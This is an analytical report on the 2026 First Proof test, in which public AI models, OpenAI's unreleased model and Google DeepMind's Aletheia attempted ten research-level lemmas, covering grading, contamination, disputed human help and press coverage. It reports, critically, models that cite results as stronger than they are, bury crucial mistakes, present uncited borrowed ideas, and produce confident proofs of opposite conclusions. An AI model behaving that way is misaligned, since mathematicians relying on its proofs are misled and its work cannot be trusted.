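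Williams's question shows how a model can give a mathematically correct answer that is worth almost nothing. She asked for a Markov chain, a system that jumps at random between states, with the chances of each jump depending only on the current state. If such a chain runs for long enough, it usually settles into spending a fixed share of its time in each state, and these shares are called its stationary distribution. Williams specified the shares using two families of polynomials and asked whether a "nontrivial" chain produces them.

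The best answers used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that builds a chain for any chosen distribution. Suppose there are three states and the chain should spend 1/2 of its time in state 1, 1/3 in state 2 and 1/6 in state 3. At each step, the algorithm proposes a move to one of the other two states, chosen with equal probability. If the proposed state has a larger target share than the current one, the chain always moves. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the proposed state's share divided by the current state's share.

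From state 1, the chain proposes state 2 half the time and accepts with probability $(1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3$. The probability of a move from 1 to 2 is therefore $1/2 \times 2/3 = 1/3$. In the other direction it always accepts, so the probability is 1/2. The full set of probabilities is:

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| State 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
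| State 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

To see why this works, suppose the chain already has the target shares. It is in state 1 half the time and moves to state 2 with probability 1/3, so jumps from 1 to 2 make up $1/2 \times 1/3 = 1/6$ of all steps. Jumps from 2 to 1 make up $1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$. The two flows cancel, as do the flows between every other pair of states, so the shares never change.

The problem is that the rules use the target shares from the start. The same recipe gives a chain for any positive numbers that add up to 1, not just 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. This is very useful to a statistician who has a formula for a distribution and wants to sample from it. But we learn nothing from it about Williams's polynomials, because it would have worked equally well for any other polynomials that gave positive shares.

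Williams had anticipated this and defined "nontrivial" in her question to mean that the rules of the chain should not be described using the polynomials that give the shares. Some answers replaced these polynomials with an equivalent formula that she and Houcine Ben Dali had published earlier. She was right to count these answers as trivial because they use the same construction in different notation, though one could argue that they meet her condition as written.

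The solution that she wanted is in Ben Dali and Williams (2026), in *A probabilistic interpretation for interpolation Macdonald polynomials*. Numbered particles sit at $n$ sites around a ring, and the number 0 stands for an empty site. A bell rings at a random site. The particle there sets off clockwise and pushes out a particle with a smaller number, which pushes out another, and so on until one of them lands in the empty site. The site with the bell is now empty. In a second step, this vacancy goes to site 1 and travels clockwise towards the bell, and it may push out particles on the way, which then travel on in its place. When a traveller reaches site $k$ and finds a particle with a smaller number than its own, for example, it takes the site with probability

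$$\frac{(1-t)\,x_k}{x_k - t^{2-n}}$$

where $t$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and $x_k$ is a number attached to the site. The other rules are about as simple, and the polynomials appear in none of them. The theorem is that the ring nevertheless spends the share of its time in each arrangement that the polynomials predict. Unlike the Metropolis–Hastings chain, this one connects the polynomials to something that looks unrelated to them.

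The models' other common response was to swap the polynomials for a simpler family, for which Williams and two co-authors had already found a chain. Ben Dali and Williams explain that the new chain reduces to this older one when the numbers $x_k$ become very large, because its second step then does nothing. The models had reproduced only the part of the answer that was already known.

A single attempt is not enough to tell whether the public models of the time could have found the new part. Armstrong and colleagues had models try many times and audit one another's work. They reported an AI solution to question 3 that was still being audited when they wrote.

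### The two correct answers

#### Question 9

Kileel had asked for a fixed set of polynomial equations that detects whether a collection of unknown scaling factors has a certain simple structure. The best answer gave the same equations as Kileel's solution. They require the determinant of every five-by-five block of large matrices built from the data to be zero. The AI proof that these equations work was different from Kileel's. Kileel called part of the AI proof "somewhat fidgety" but judged the answer essentially correct.

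Other runs on the same question produced arguments that no such equations exist. Kileel knew which answer was right, but a mathematician who didn't would have had two confidently written proofs with opposite conclusions, and would have had to find the mistake in one before using either.

#### Question 10

Kolda's question came from the analysis of large data tables with missing entries. It leads to a system of equations with $nr$ unknowns, where $n$ is the size of the table in one direction and $r$ measures the complexity of the model fitted to it. A standard solver needs on the order of $n^3r^3$ operations. Kolda asked how an iterative method, which improves an approximate solution step by step, could do better.

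Most of the computation in each step is a multiplication that involves all $q$ known entries of the table. For each known entry, Kolda's solution multiplies a row of a matrix $K$ by the current approximation, which takes about $nqr$ operations in total. But $K$ has only $n$ different rows, so most of this work is repeated. Multiplying each row once and storing the results to look up later takes about $n^2r + qr$ operations. If $n$ is 100, $r$ is 10 and $q$ is 100,000, this reduces the multiplication from 100 million operations to 1.1 million.

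Kolda wrote that the best AI solution was better than her own because it needed less computation, using an insight that was "obvious in hindsight" but that she had not seen. She found the two models' answers so similar that she suspected a common source, and a search for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" led her to a 2016 paper by Airola and Pahikkala. *Fast Kronecker product kernel methods via generalized vec trick* had used the idea to speed up machine learning on incomplete networks, for tasks such as predicting which drugs act on which proteins. Kolda wasn't sure that it was the only source, but neither model had cited it or any other for the idea.

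The organisers' own definition requires a solution to meet the literature's standards of scholarship as well as rigour. Kolda acknowledged that one AI proof lacked proper citations but accepted it anyway. A stricter judge could have scored the public models at one out of ten.

The wording of the question probably helped too. Kolda had reworded it after early results that she called "disappointing" in the interview The Star reprinted. In the final version, she names the iterative method to use, lists what the answer should explain and warns against one kind of computationally intensive calculation. This is fair, since a colleague would want the same information. It suggests that some failures on research questions come from how the questions are written, but the other contributors don't report a similar before-and-after test in their comments.

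### How much contamination mattered

The organisers found a close source for three of the ten questions: the sketch on Hairer's website for question 1, a 2024 paper by Kileel and two co-authors for question 9, and the 2016 paper for question 10. Scientific American overstated the overlap a little when it reported that a proof "nearly identical to the ninth problem" already existed. The 2024 theorem covers arrays of numbers with three indices and the question is about arrays with four, so a model that knew the paper would have had what Kileel called a "warm-start" but would still have had to adapt the theorem. Kileel compared the AI proof with his own proof for question 9 rather than the one from 2024, so it isn't clear how much the model borrowed. The prompt for that run discouraged web search, but the paper could still have been in the training data.

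Both correct answers were to questions on this short list. The chance of that would have been 1 in 15 if the two successes had been distributed at random among the ten questions. Blumberg concluded in Columbia News that the models could solve the problems closest to the existing literature.

He was probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kolda searched for a source because the answers to her question were good. Nobody reported searching as hard for sources for the questions that the models got wrong, some of which may also have been closely related to published work. A close source was also clearly not enough to produce a correct proof. ChatGPT had Hairer's sketch but could not complete it, and the answers to question 5 followed a published proof but still got details wrong.

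Because of contamination, neither correct answer is strong evidence that the models can come up with new ideas. Contamination matters less to someone who needs a lemma proved. Kolda, for example, is an expert on this kind of calculation but had not thought of using the technique, which had been in print for ten years. She planned to use parts of the AI solution in her own work and hoped to do a better job of crediting the people who had the idea first.

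## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported

OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the highest scores in the first batch, using systems no one else could run. OpenAI's researchers spent a week prompting an unreleased model by hand and published an attempt at every problem. A team at Google DeepMind ran an automatic system on the problems without intervening and published only the answers it returned. OpenAI eventually stood by five of its proofs, and most of the experts Google DeepMind consulted accepted six of its system's answers.

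### OpenAI's week-long sprint

OpenAI's model was still in training when the organisers published the problems on Thursday 5 February. Its developers wanted it to reason more rigorously and to think for many hours at a time. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, gave it the problems over the weekend, and it solved questions 9 and 10, the same two that the public models solved. As training went on, newer versions solved at least three more by the team's estimate, including question 6 and, two days later, question 4. In OpenAI's account, Lee called it "pretty incredible to watch a model get tangibly smarter day by day".

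Training may not explain all of the improvement. By the end of the week, the researchers had also seen more failed attempts and knew better which approaches were worth retrying. OpenAI did not report running the early and late versions under the same conditions, so readers cannot separate the effect of training from that of the researchers' experience.

OpenAI posted its proofs at midnight Pacific time, about a minute after the organisers' solutions became readable. The proofs fill more than 60 pages of OpenAI's *First Proof?* (2026), far too much to have copied in a minute. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote on social media that six of the ten had "a high chance of being correct". Later that day, Scientific American reported that mathematicians had already pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six.

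On 20 February OpenAI withdrew its claim about question 2, citing the organisers' comments and further analysis by other mathematicians, which left its claims about questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. It said several of its other attempts were still under review, but the number has hardly changed since. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), a review written at Stanford in November, still credits OpenAI with about five.

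OpenAI did not include its model's attempt at question 1 among its five, even though the model correctly concluded that the shifted random field is not comparable to the original. That answer would have earned credit on a yes-or-no test, but the argument depends on a proposition about how the field behaves at very small scales. Instead of proving the proposition in full, the model gave "a convenient repackaging" of estimates from the literature.

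OpenAI also suggested, as a human comparison, that an academic department with enough expertise in the right subjects "could conceivably solve many of the problems in one week". Nobody has tried this, but the comparison is more modest than one might expect from a company describing its own success.

### Google DeepMind's Aletheia

Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, is built around the Gemini Deep Think model. One part writes a proof, another checks it, and the first revises it if the checker finds a problem. Feng and colleagues reported on 24 February that Aletheia had autonomously solved six of the ten problems.

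The team pasted each question into Aletheia word for word from the organisers' file. They then passed each answer to Gemini 3 Deep Think with a fixed prompt to referee it as if for a top journal. Proofs the model rated correct went through unchanged, the model corrected those it rated fixable, and the team dropped those it rated wrong. People read only the final output, and they didn't ask Aletheia to clarify anything, even when they couldn't follow a step.

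Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia. Aletheia A used the same underlying model as the February release of Gemini 3 Deep Think, and Aletheia B used a model from January. Neither produced a solution to questions 1, 3, 4 or 6. In some cases the system explicitly gave up, in others it ran out of time, and the refereeing prompt filtered out one attempt by Aletheia B at question 3.

Feng and colleagues had designed Aletheia to give up when it could not find a proof. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its answers were more often right, because experts have little time to check proofs. This is a sensible response to the many wrong proofs that Litt complained about during the test week. It also worked fairly well, as experts eventually accepted nine of the 12 answers that the two versions returned to the other six questions. OpenAI, by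 contrast, published ten attempts and stood by five, which its staff and outside experts had to identify.

The refereeing prompt was less useful. It passed all three answers that the experts later rejected. One was Aletheia A's attempt at question 7, which the model classed as fixable and rewrote. The new version still contained the public models' mistake about Euler characteristics.

Aletheia B solved question 7, which may be the most impressive result of the first batch. Weinberger had listed the problem as open in a 2023 book, before he and two colleagues solved it. Question 7 also took Aletheia by far the most computation. Feng and colleagues compared the computation for each problem with that for an Erdős problem that an earlier version had solved. Every First Proof answer took more, and question 7 took about ten times as much as anything they had seen before.

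### Two attempts at question 2

OpenAI's withdrawn proof and Aletheia's accepted one start in the same way, which makes it possible to see where they part.

The function $W$ has to work for Nelson's whole family of cases, and both systems chose one that is zero outside a limited region. They then had to show that in each case a second function $V$ makes a certain integral nonzero, which is the step where ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had failed.

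OpenAI's model tried to describe a suitable $V$ explicitly, using a proposition that it introduced as "a standard piece of local newform theory" and supported with references. OpenAI did not say which step of the proof had failed, but this proposition is an obvious candidate, given what happened to ChatGPT at the same point.

Aletheia A's proof never identifies $V$. Each case in the family comes with a whole number $c$, which measures its complexity, and a special function called the newform. If $c$ is 0, the newform itself gives a nonzero integral. If $c$ is at least 1, the argument uses two standard facts:

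- The newform stays the same under a certain group of matrices that depends on $c$.
- No function in that case, apart from zero, stays the same under the larger group that belongs to $c-1$.

Now suppose the integral were zero for the newform and every shifted copy of it. A short calculation with finite Fourier series shows that the average of the newform over the larger group would then be nonzero. But an average over a group is always unchanged by that group, so by the second fact it must be zero. This contradiction shows that at least one shifted copy gives a nonzero integral.

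The proof does not show which copy works, but Nelson had only asked whether a suitable $V$ exists. The argument takes about three pages, and Feng and colleagues had only two corrections, both to make a citation more precise. It shows that AI proofs of the time did not always become vague at the hard step.

### How Google DeepMind judged its own proofs

There was no official grading, so each company had to find its own experts. OpenAI wrote that it had received feedback from experts but did not say how many there were or how they judged each problem. Feng and colleagues reported both, which makes their claim easier to examine and criticise.

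Feng and colleagues took "correct" to mean publishable after minor revisions. This was a reasonable choice, and Abouzaid and colleagues used almost the same standard for a passing grade in June. But the organisers had also asked for citations with precise statement numbers, and Feng and colleagues conceded that many of Aletheia's proofs lacked them. A judge who required such citations would have given Aletheia a lower score.

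At least two academic mathematicians assessed each problem, and the team asked for more opinions when the first experts were unsure. The team chose all the experts, some of whom were partly affiliated with Google, and the experts knew whose work they were reading. For questions 2 and 5, the paper's summary table gives four experts out of four, while its text gives three out of three, but both verdicts are unanimous either way.

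The experts disagreed only about question 8. Three outside specialists had accepted Aletheia B's proof before the deadline, but a mathematician inside Google had doubts, so the team consulted more people. Five out of seven accepted it: three of the four specialists in symplectic geometry and two of the three mathematicians from neighbouring fields. None of them thought the argument contained an error, but they disagreed about whether a proof with some sketchy steps needs only "minor" revisions. The team could have stopped after the first three acceptances, so its decision to keep asking is some reason to trust the other verdicts.

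It is also clear from the paper how unstable such verdicts are. Feng and colleagues e-mailed their solutions to the organisers at 11:07 p.m. on 13 February, 52 minutes before the official ones became readable, because they did not yet have internal permission to publish. The e-mail included ratings of nine answers from the two versions, and the team later reversed three of them:

- **Aletheia A on question 8** went from correct to inadequate after a closer reading. Three out of three experts had accepted it at first.
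- **Aletheia B on question 7** went from probably incorrect to correct. The answer had arrived late, and the team had guessed that such a complicated proof was wrong.
- **Aletheia A on question 10** went from incorrect to correct, because the lead author had misunderstood an expert.

At the deadline, the team believed that Aletheia had solved five problems, and the sixth came from a second look at question 7. Abouzaid later confirmed that the solutions had existed before the deadline, which rules out copying from the official solutions but does not show that the proofs were correct.

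A little evidence comes from outside the company. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, collected 21 proofs of First Proof problems that experts had labelled valid or invalid, including some by Aletheia and OpenAI. An AI agent tried to write out every step of each proof in detail. It rejected all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the 11 valid ones. Sun attributes the other three rejections to the agent missing unstated conventions, rather than to mistakes in the proofs. This is weak support for the companies' verdicts, because the checker was itself a language model and it rejected more than a quarter of the proofs that experts had labelled valid.

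### Results by problem

The table compares the two companies' results with those from the organisers' tests of public models. The last column shows how many experts accepted Aletheia's better answer.

| Question | Public models | OpenAI | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | Experts accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | Not claimed | No solution | No solution | – |
| 2 | Failed | Withdrawn | Correct | Correct | All 3 or 4 |
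| 3 | Failed | Not claimed | No solution | No solution | – |
| 4 | Failed | Likely correct | No solution | No solution | – |
| 5 | Failed | Likely correct | Correct | Misread the question | All 3 or 4 |
| 6 | Failed | Likely correct | No solution | No solution | – |
| 7 | Failed | Not claimed | Critical flaw | Correct | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | Failed | Not claimed | Inadequate | Correct, but disputed | 5 of 7 |
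| 9 | Correct | Likely correct | Correct | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| 10 | Correct | Likely correct | Correct | Correct | 2 of 2 |

Both companies solved questions 5, 9 and 10. Only OpenAI solved 4 and 6, and only Google DeepMind solved 2, 7 and 8. Between them, they solved eight of the ten questions, all except 1 and 3.

Aletheia A and Aletheia B both gave correct answers to question 10, and each counts as one solved problem, but the experts preferred Aletheia A's. It does the work that depends on the number of known entries in the data table once, in advance, so the method's repeated steps don't get slower as the table fills up.

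### Two, five, six or eight

A February headline could have accurately reported either that AI had failed eight of the ten problems or that it had solved eight, because the two counts measured different things.

The public models scored two after one or a few tries. That score is the best guide to what a mathematician with a subscription could have expected that month from pasting in a lemma.

OpenAI scored five after a week with an unreleased model that kept changing. For some problems, people made several attempts and chose the best. The score is a reasonable estimate of what one company could achieve with its newest model and its own experts, but a poor measure of how often the model succeeds when nobody chooses among its attempts.

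Google DeepMind's score of six counts the better of two answers to each question. Aletheia A solved four problems and Aletheia B solved five. Only one version was right on questions 5, 7 and 8, so picking between the two answers at random would have given 4.5 correct proofs on average. Of the two companies' scores, Google DeepMind's is closer to what an AI system did by itself, but it still includes some help from people who could tell a good proof from a bad one.

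Between them, OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved eight of the ten problems, but neither system solved eight by itself, and a mathematician with access to both would still have had to work out which proofs to believe. The combined total tends to rise with the number of participants, even if none of their systems improves. If one system solves five problems out of ten, another solves six, and success with one is independent of success with the other, they should have about $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 3$ problems in common and solve eight between them, which is what happened. On the same assumption, a third system that solved half the problems would be expected to raise the total to nine.

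Eight is the right number for judging whether current AI can prove a given kind of lemma at all, but two was much closer in February for someone deciding whether to use AI the following week. Scientific American wrote in June that the companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models, but better models may not explain the whole gap. Two of Google's researchers got a solution to question 10 as efficient as Aletheia A's from the public Gemini 3 Deep Think by sampling many outputs and combining the best ones by hand.

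### Whether human input broke the rules

OpenAI wrote in the abstract of its original document that its models had generated and typeset all the attempts, and did not mention human help there. It was much more open in its account of 20 February. It said its researchers had sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful in an earlier attempt. After hearing from experts, they had asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They had also set up exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.

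Some of this help was hard to reconcile with the organisers' definition of an autonomous solution, and Scientific American pointed out that the rules forbid human mathematical "input or prodding". The trade publication The Stack was harsher, referring to "rule-breaking human prompting" in the summary under the headline of its article *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*.

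OpenAI replied that the supervision had been limited, but conceded that a fast sprint was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". It offered to discuss a more rigorous experiment with the organisers. It also published a prompting method that was supposed to produce similar results without human intervention, but The Stack reported that OpenAI had tested the method on only one of the proofs.

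How serious the breach was depends on the kind of help. Choosing the best of several attempts adds no mathematics, and the rules did not clearly forbid it. Asking a model to expand a step is harder to classify. Feng and colleagues thought that such a proof could still count as autonomous if the full transcript were public and observers agreed that the person had contributed no mathematics. They added that it takes an expert to know which steps to ask about.

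The retry suggestions are the most doubtful. On question 6, a prompt named a method for the model to use. OpenAI says of its suggestions in general that the strategies came from the model's own earlier attempts. If that was true here, the model came up with the method, but a person still chose it. On a problem like Spielman's, where the main difficulty is finding an approach that can be completed, that choice could be a large part of the work. It looks very much like helping the model to isolate the core of the problem, which the organisers had ruled out.

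Abouzaid and colleagues had asked participants to share complete transcripts if possible. OpenAI's researchers had not kept clear ones, according to The Stack, so the company added an appendix of prompts meant to simulate what they had done. An outsider can't tell from a simulation how many hints the model received or how much each one revealed.

Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that there had been "absolutely no human intervention" while Aletheia produced its solutions, and they published the raw prompts and outputs. They admitted using their own expertise to choose a preferred answer to each question. They believed the rules allowed this, but thought that choosing from many attempts could give a participant a huge advantage unrelated to the AI's ability. Their own advantage was probably small because they had only two versions to choose from.

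The dispute matters most for questions 4 and 6, the only two that OpenAI solved and Aletheia did not. OpenAI's model solved 9 and 10 on the first weekend, as the public models did, and Aletheia solved 5 without help. Lee wrote that the team was particularly pleased about 6 and 4 because many of them knew those fields. That knowledge would also have made it easier for them to recognise a promising strategy. The match between the team's expertise and the problems only OpenAI solved could be a coincidence, since the two systems also used different models. On a strict reading that excludes everything OpenAI submitted, the companies' total falls from eight to six.

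## Scientific American's two verdicts

Joseph Howlett covered the first batch twice for Scientific American. His first article, published on 14 February, the day the solutions came out, had a headline that called the results mixed and opened with the verdict that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". In his second, on 16 March, the line under the headline called the results "surprising", and he reported that some experts saw the round as a pivotal moment. He had better evidence by then, but he was also judging the results by a different standard.

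### What Howlett could know on 14 February

OpenAI posted its proofs at 3 a.m. on the US east coast, and Howlett's article appeared the same day. The organisers' comments on their own tests were already available, so he had a reliable score of two for public models. He also knew that OpenAI claimed six and that its researchers had used "expert feedback". Mathematicians had already found a possible hole in at least one of the six proofs, and he knew that too.

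He couldn't know whether the other proofs were right, because specialists had only had them for a few hours, and he warned that proper vetting would take days. He had no results from Google DeepMind, which didn't report its score until 24 February. He also couldn't tell how much people had contributed to the other submissions, several of which looked like they came from week-long dialogues with a model.

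Some of Howlett's conclusions didn't depend on this information. He wrote that no model had come close to solving all ten problems, which was safe to say, since even OpenAI claimed only six. He was also right that it was too soon to say how many problems AI had solved without human help.

He went beyond the evidence when he wrote that outside submissions "didn't seem to fare much better" than the organisers' tests. This was roughly true of the groups using public models, but OpenAI's final score was five, which nobody could have ruled out on the first morning.

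The problem with the opening verdict is instead that it hardly depended on the test. Even a perfect score on ten ready-made lemmas would not have shown that AI could do the rest of a mathematician's job, so Howlett could have written the same sentence a week earlier. It was a reasonable thing to tell readers worried about the profession, but they learned little from it about how the models had done.

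### Mathematicians' reactions that day

Howlett quoted three mathematicians from outside the organising team, and their reactions differ mainly because they had expected different things.

Litt said he had expected "maybe two to three unambiguously correct solutions from publicly available models", and that ten would have been very surprising. Public models had solved two in the organisers' tests, which matched his expectation, although he described it after the scores came out.

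Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University had heard from colleagues who were "in shock". He said the tools were coming to change mathematics and that "it's happening now". Armstrong was more involved in the test than the article indicates, since he had worked on the problems himself that week and co-wrote *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*. Howlett himself added that AI probably could not have produced even a few valid solutions to research problems just months before.

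Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, thought the models "seem to have struggled" and was "somewhat disappointed". He had recently used AI to solve an Erdős problem. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, a Nature feature from May, that Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price routinely ask ChatGPT to look for mistakes in its own proofs and correct them, repeating this until it reports no more. If Barreto already worked like this in February, he was used to getting more out of a public model than the organisers could in one try.

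The most disappointed of the three had already had a success with AI, and the people in shock had presumably expected very little. None of them disputed the score. Readers would have learned more about how good the models were from the organisers' comments on the individual proofs.

### "19th-century mathematics"

Abouzaid told Howlett that the correct AI solutions he had seen "have the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", whereas he and his colleagues were trying to build the mathematics of the 21st century.

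Howlett explained the remark on 25 March in a Scientific American podcast, *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026). Mathematicians often prove a statement by inventing a concept that captures why it is true and is easier to work with than earlier ones. The concept may then help with other problems. AI systems seemed to assemble existing tools instead, often by a roundabout route and with a lot of brute force. A reader can follow each step of such a proof and believe the statement without seeing why it had to be true.

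Abouzaid was judging from very few examples. His team's own tests had produced correct answers to only two questions, and Kolda thought the AI method for one of them was better than hers. Abouzaid's description may well have fitted most AI proofs that winter. But a set of short lemmas was poorly suited to showing whether AI can invent concepts, or to testing Hairer's similar claim about new ideas.

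Howlett mentioned a counterexample from the same week. Several mathematicians had reviewed an AI proof on one of the discussion servers and found it correct and "quite beautiful", with an approach they would never have thought of. He didn't name the problem or the system, so his account is hard to check.

A better-documented case came in April, when Price used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Earlier attempts began by translating the problem into probability. ChatGPT left it in its original terms, though Tao said that its solution still implicitly linked numbers and probability. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the solution to a chess opening that players had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". This one proof suggests that the style Abouzaid had remarked on in the solutions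 he saw in February was not a fixed limit of language models, though it doesn't refute what he said about those solutions.

### Coverage between the two articles

Two days after Howlett's first article, the technology site eWeek ran nearly the opposite headline, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026). Harvey contrasted OpenAI's five solutions with the public models' two and joked that a tenured professor somewhere was nervously refreshing their LinkedIn page. OpenAI's Pachocki had called the week a chaotic sprint whose methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". Harvey took this as a sign of how much better the company would do with a serious effort.

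The number in this headline has held up better than the rest of the article. Pachocki had evidently dropped one of his six claims by 16 February, and OpenAI has stood by the other five. "Impossible" was wrong, even in quotation marks, because people had already solved all ten problems. Harvey also wrote that OpenAI had not given the model any proof strategies. That claim was at best incomplete, since OpenAI said in its fuller account on 20 February that its researchers had sometimes suggested which strategies to retry.

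Columbia News published its interview with Blumberg the same day OpenAI published its account. When he was asked how the models had done, Blumberg gave the organisers' score of two and did not mention the companies. His answer was accurate for his own team's tests, but readers of the interview alone would not have learned that anyone had done better.

The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) came out on 6 March and called the results "mixed, but remarkable". The phrase falls neatly between Howlett's two verdicts, and it was a fair description of what people knew by then. The article under it was less reliable:

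- It gives OpenAI's claims in the wrong order. Readers learn that the company believed it had solved five problems and that Pachocki "later updated that number to six". He had claimed six on 14 February, and the number then fell to five.
- It leaves out Google DeepMind's six, which had been public for ten days.
- It leaves the final verdict to a formal peer review. The organisers had no such review planned for the first batch.

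The first mistake matters most because it makes a retraction look like progress. OpenAI had slightly overestimated its results, but a count that rose as experts looked more closely would suggest that the company had been modest.

### The article of 16 March

Howlett's second article, "As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future", appeared two days after the organisers announced another batch of problems. By then he could report five apparently correct proofs from OpenAI and six from Google DeepMind, though he noted that experts disagreed about one of DeepMind's.

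Williams said the organisers "were quite impressed with how the AI models did". She thought the problems were at the forefront of what AI could solve, "perhaps together with experts", and was surprised that each company had solved several problems that the other had not. Litt said the performance was "higher than I expected" and that capabilities had clearly been improving very fast.

Howlett attributes the view that the round was pivotal only to "some experts", and none of the people quoted calls it that. He probably meant that the results had convinced some mathematicians that AI was moving faster than they had thought, as he said in the podcast.

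The article is not a celebration. Litt said that the models had together solved "maybe eight of the problems" but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The successes and the garbage probably came largely from different places. OpenAI's whole submission was a little over 60 pages, and Google DeepMind's two versions of Aletheia returned 12 answers between them. If Litt's estimate is even roughly right, most of those pages must have come from people using public models. (Scientific American blurred this by reporting that both companies had posted responses to all ten problems. Aletheia gave no answer to four.)

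Litt also complained that the models "are not very honest". They would cite a published result as though it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Students make errors too, he said, but they aren't trying to. A referee who knows where students tend to go wrong can read the rest of a proof quickly, but a model's mistake may be in a routine step, so checking takes longer. Abouzaid said the difficulty of checking was one of the lessons of the round. He kept finding errors that no person who understood the words in the proof would make.

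### What had changed

The evidence had improved, though less than the change of tone suggests. The highest result was six problems on both dates, claimed by OpenAI on 14 February and scored by Google DeepMind on 16 March. But OpenAI's claim was only a few hours old at the time, whereas experts chosen by Google DeepMind had examined its score. Two companies had also now done about equally well with different systems. Those are good reasons to take the results more seriously, because one company's success could have been a fluke or mostly the work of its staff.

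Howlett also changed the count. His February article focused on the organisers' count of two and mentioned OpenAI's six further down as an unconfirmed claim. In March he gave the combined total of eight, which no single system had reached.

The largest change was the standard of comparison. In February he compared the models with a perfect score and with a working mathematician, and they fell short of both. In March he compared them with what mathematicians had expected. Six out of ten can be a mixed result by February's standards and a surprisingly good one by March's, so the two verdicts need not conflict.

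Litt's two comments are consistent for the same reason. He expected two or three from public models, and that was accurate. When he said a month later that the performance was higher than he expected, Howlett had just described the companies' results, and Litt had made no forecast about those in the February article.

Howlett didn't withdraw his original verdict either. Litt told him in March that he didn't expect to be useless in five years and thought he would be doing the best work of his life with these tools. In April, Quanta Magazine was much more enthusiastic about the round, but it still reported that none of the mathematicians it interviewed thought AI would replace them. People who disagreed about much else shared this view. Howlett led with it in February, but by March he was focusing on how quickly the models were improving.

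### Three problems against eight

The March article compares the results of public models with those of the two companies, which nobody could have done on 14 February. By Howlett's count, public models had solved three problems, including the organisers' two, and the companies had solved eight. He called this a "glaring chasm" and thought it cast doubt on the idea that AI would let more people contribute to mathematics.

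The public total is uncertain. In the podcast nine days later, Howlett credited the online community and some research mathematicians with only questions 9 and 10, which would make the total two. He never named the third problem, but a company had presumably also solved it, because he put the total for all AI systems at eight.

He offered three possible explanations for the gap.

OpenAI's unreleased model did no better than the public models on its first weekend. Its later successes may have come from more training, more attempts, or both.

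Google DeepMind provides the most useful comparison for judging the effect of better harnesses, since Aletheia A used the same underlying model as that month's release of Gemini 3 Deep Think. It solved four problems, one more than the public groups. The other version of Aletheia, which used a model from January, solved five. So Google DeepMind did fairly well without a model far ahead of the one it was selling. Its harness probably helped, as did a very large amount of computation, which few outsiders could have paid for.

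Howlett suggested that mathematicians might have given undisclosed help, but OpenAI had already disclosed its researchers' part on 20 February. The March article quotes Google's denial of any human intervention but doesn't mention OpenAI's account.

Part of the gap also comes from how Howlett counted. Adding the companies together gives five problems, counting Google DeepMind alone gives three, and counting only Aletheia A gives one. The public score also combines many people's efforts, but most of them used the same few models, so they would have tended to succeed and fail on the same questions.

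The companies' proofs also got more attention. Google DeepMind found at least two experts for every problem it answered, while someone who posted a proof on Discord had to hope that a specialist would read it. Castelvecchi reported in May that it was still unclear whether some of the February solutions were correct. Only one had been checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The total may therefore leave out a few correct public proofs.

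Even allowing for all this, the companies were probably ahead, since they still led by two or three problems on most ways of counting. The worry about who would benefit was reasonable at the time, but the lead did not last long. In October, First Proof (2026) reported that the public model GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of ten new problems by itself, for $36. A harness that an academic team had built on public models solved nine, for $1,888. The problems were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with February's, but outsiders who could afford it could now do at least as well with public models as either company had done eight months earlier.

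### Which verdict was more common

Surprise, the reaction in Howlett's March article, did not become the standard view. On 17 March, the day after the article appeared, The Star reprinted the New York Times interview from before the release, with its caption about "how poorly" the models perform. Readers of the reprint would have taken early February's impressions for the latest news.

Williams was more guarded in April than she had been with Howlett. In an interview published on 7 April in Society for Science's *Conversations with Maya*, she called the companies' results "more impressive" than the organisers' two. But she said it was difficult to compare the outcomes or reach a definitive conclusion because the organisers had set no strict protocol. She also said the group had started the project partly because the media coverage was so extreme, with some articles saying that AI would "solve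 math" and others that it was useless.

The main reports and interviews from the release to the end of May were as follows.

| Date | Source | Problems solved | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Scientific American | Two by public models; OpenAI claims six | "Mixed" |
| 16 February | Harvey | Five by OpenAI, two by public models | A significant success |
| 20 February | Columbia News | Two | AI solves what is close to the literature |
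| 6 March | The Sociable | Five or six by OpenAI, two by public models | "Mixed, but remarkable" |
| 16 March | Scientific American | Eight by two companies, three by the public | "Surprising" |
| 25 March | Scientific American podcast | Five and six by the companies, two by the public | Too early to say |
| 7 April | Society for Science | Two, with "more impressive" company results | No definitive conclusion |
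| 13 April | Quanta Magazine | Over half | AI has arguably finished graduate school |
| 21 May | Castelvecchi | No count | Some solutions still unverified |

Qualified verdicts were the most common. The tone depended a good deal on whose models the writer had in mind. Harvey and Quanta Magazine were the most enthusiastic and put the higher scores first, while Blumberg was cooler and gave only the public models' score. Nine pieces are too few to establish a pattern, and they aren't independent, since The Sociable repeated much of what Howlett and OpenAI had already published.

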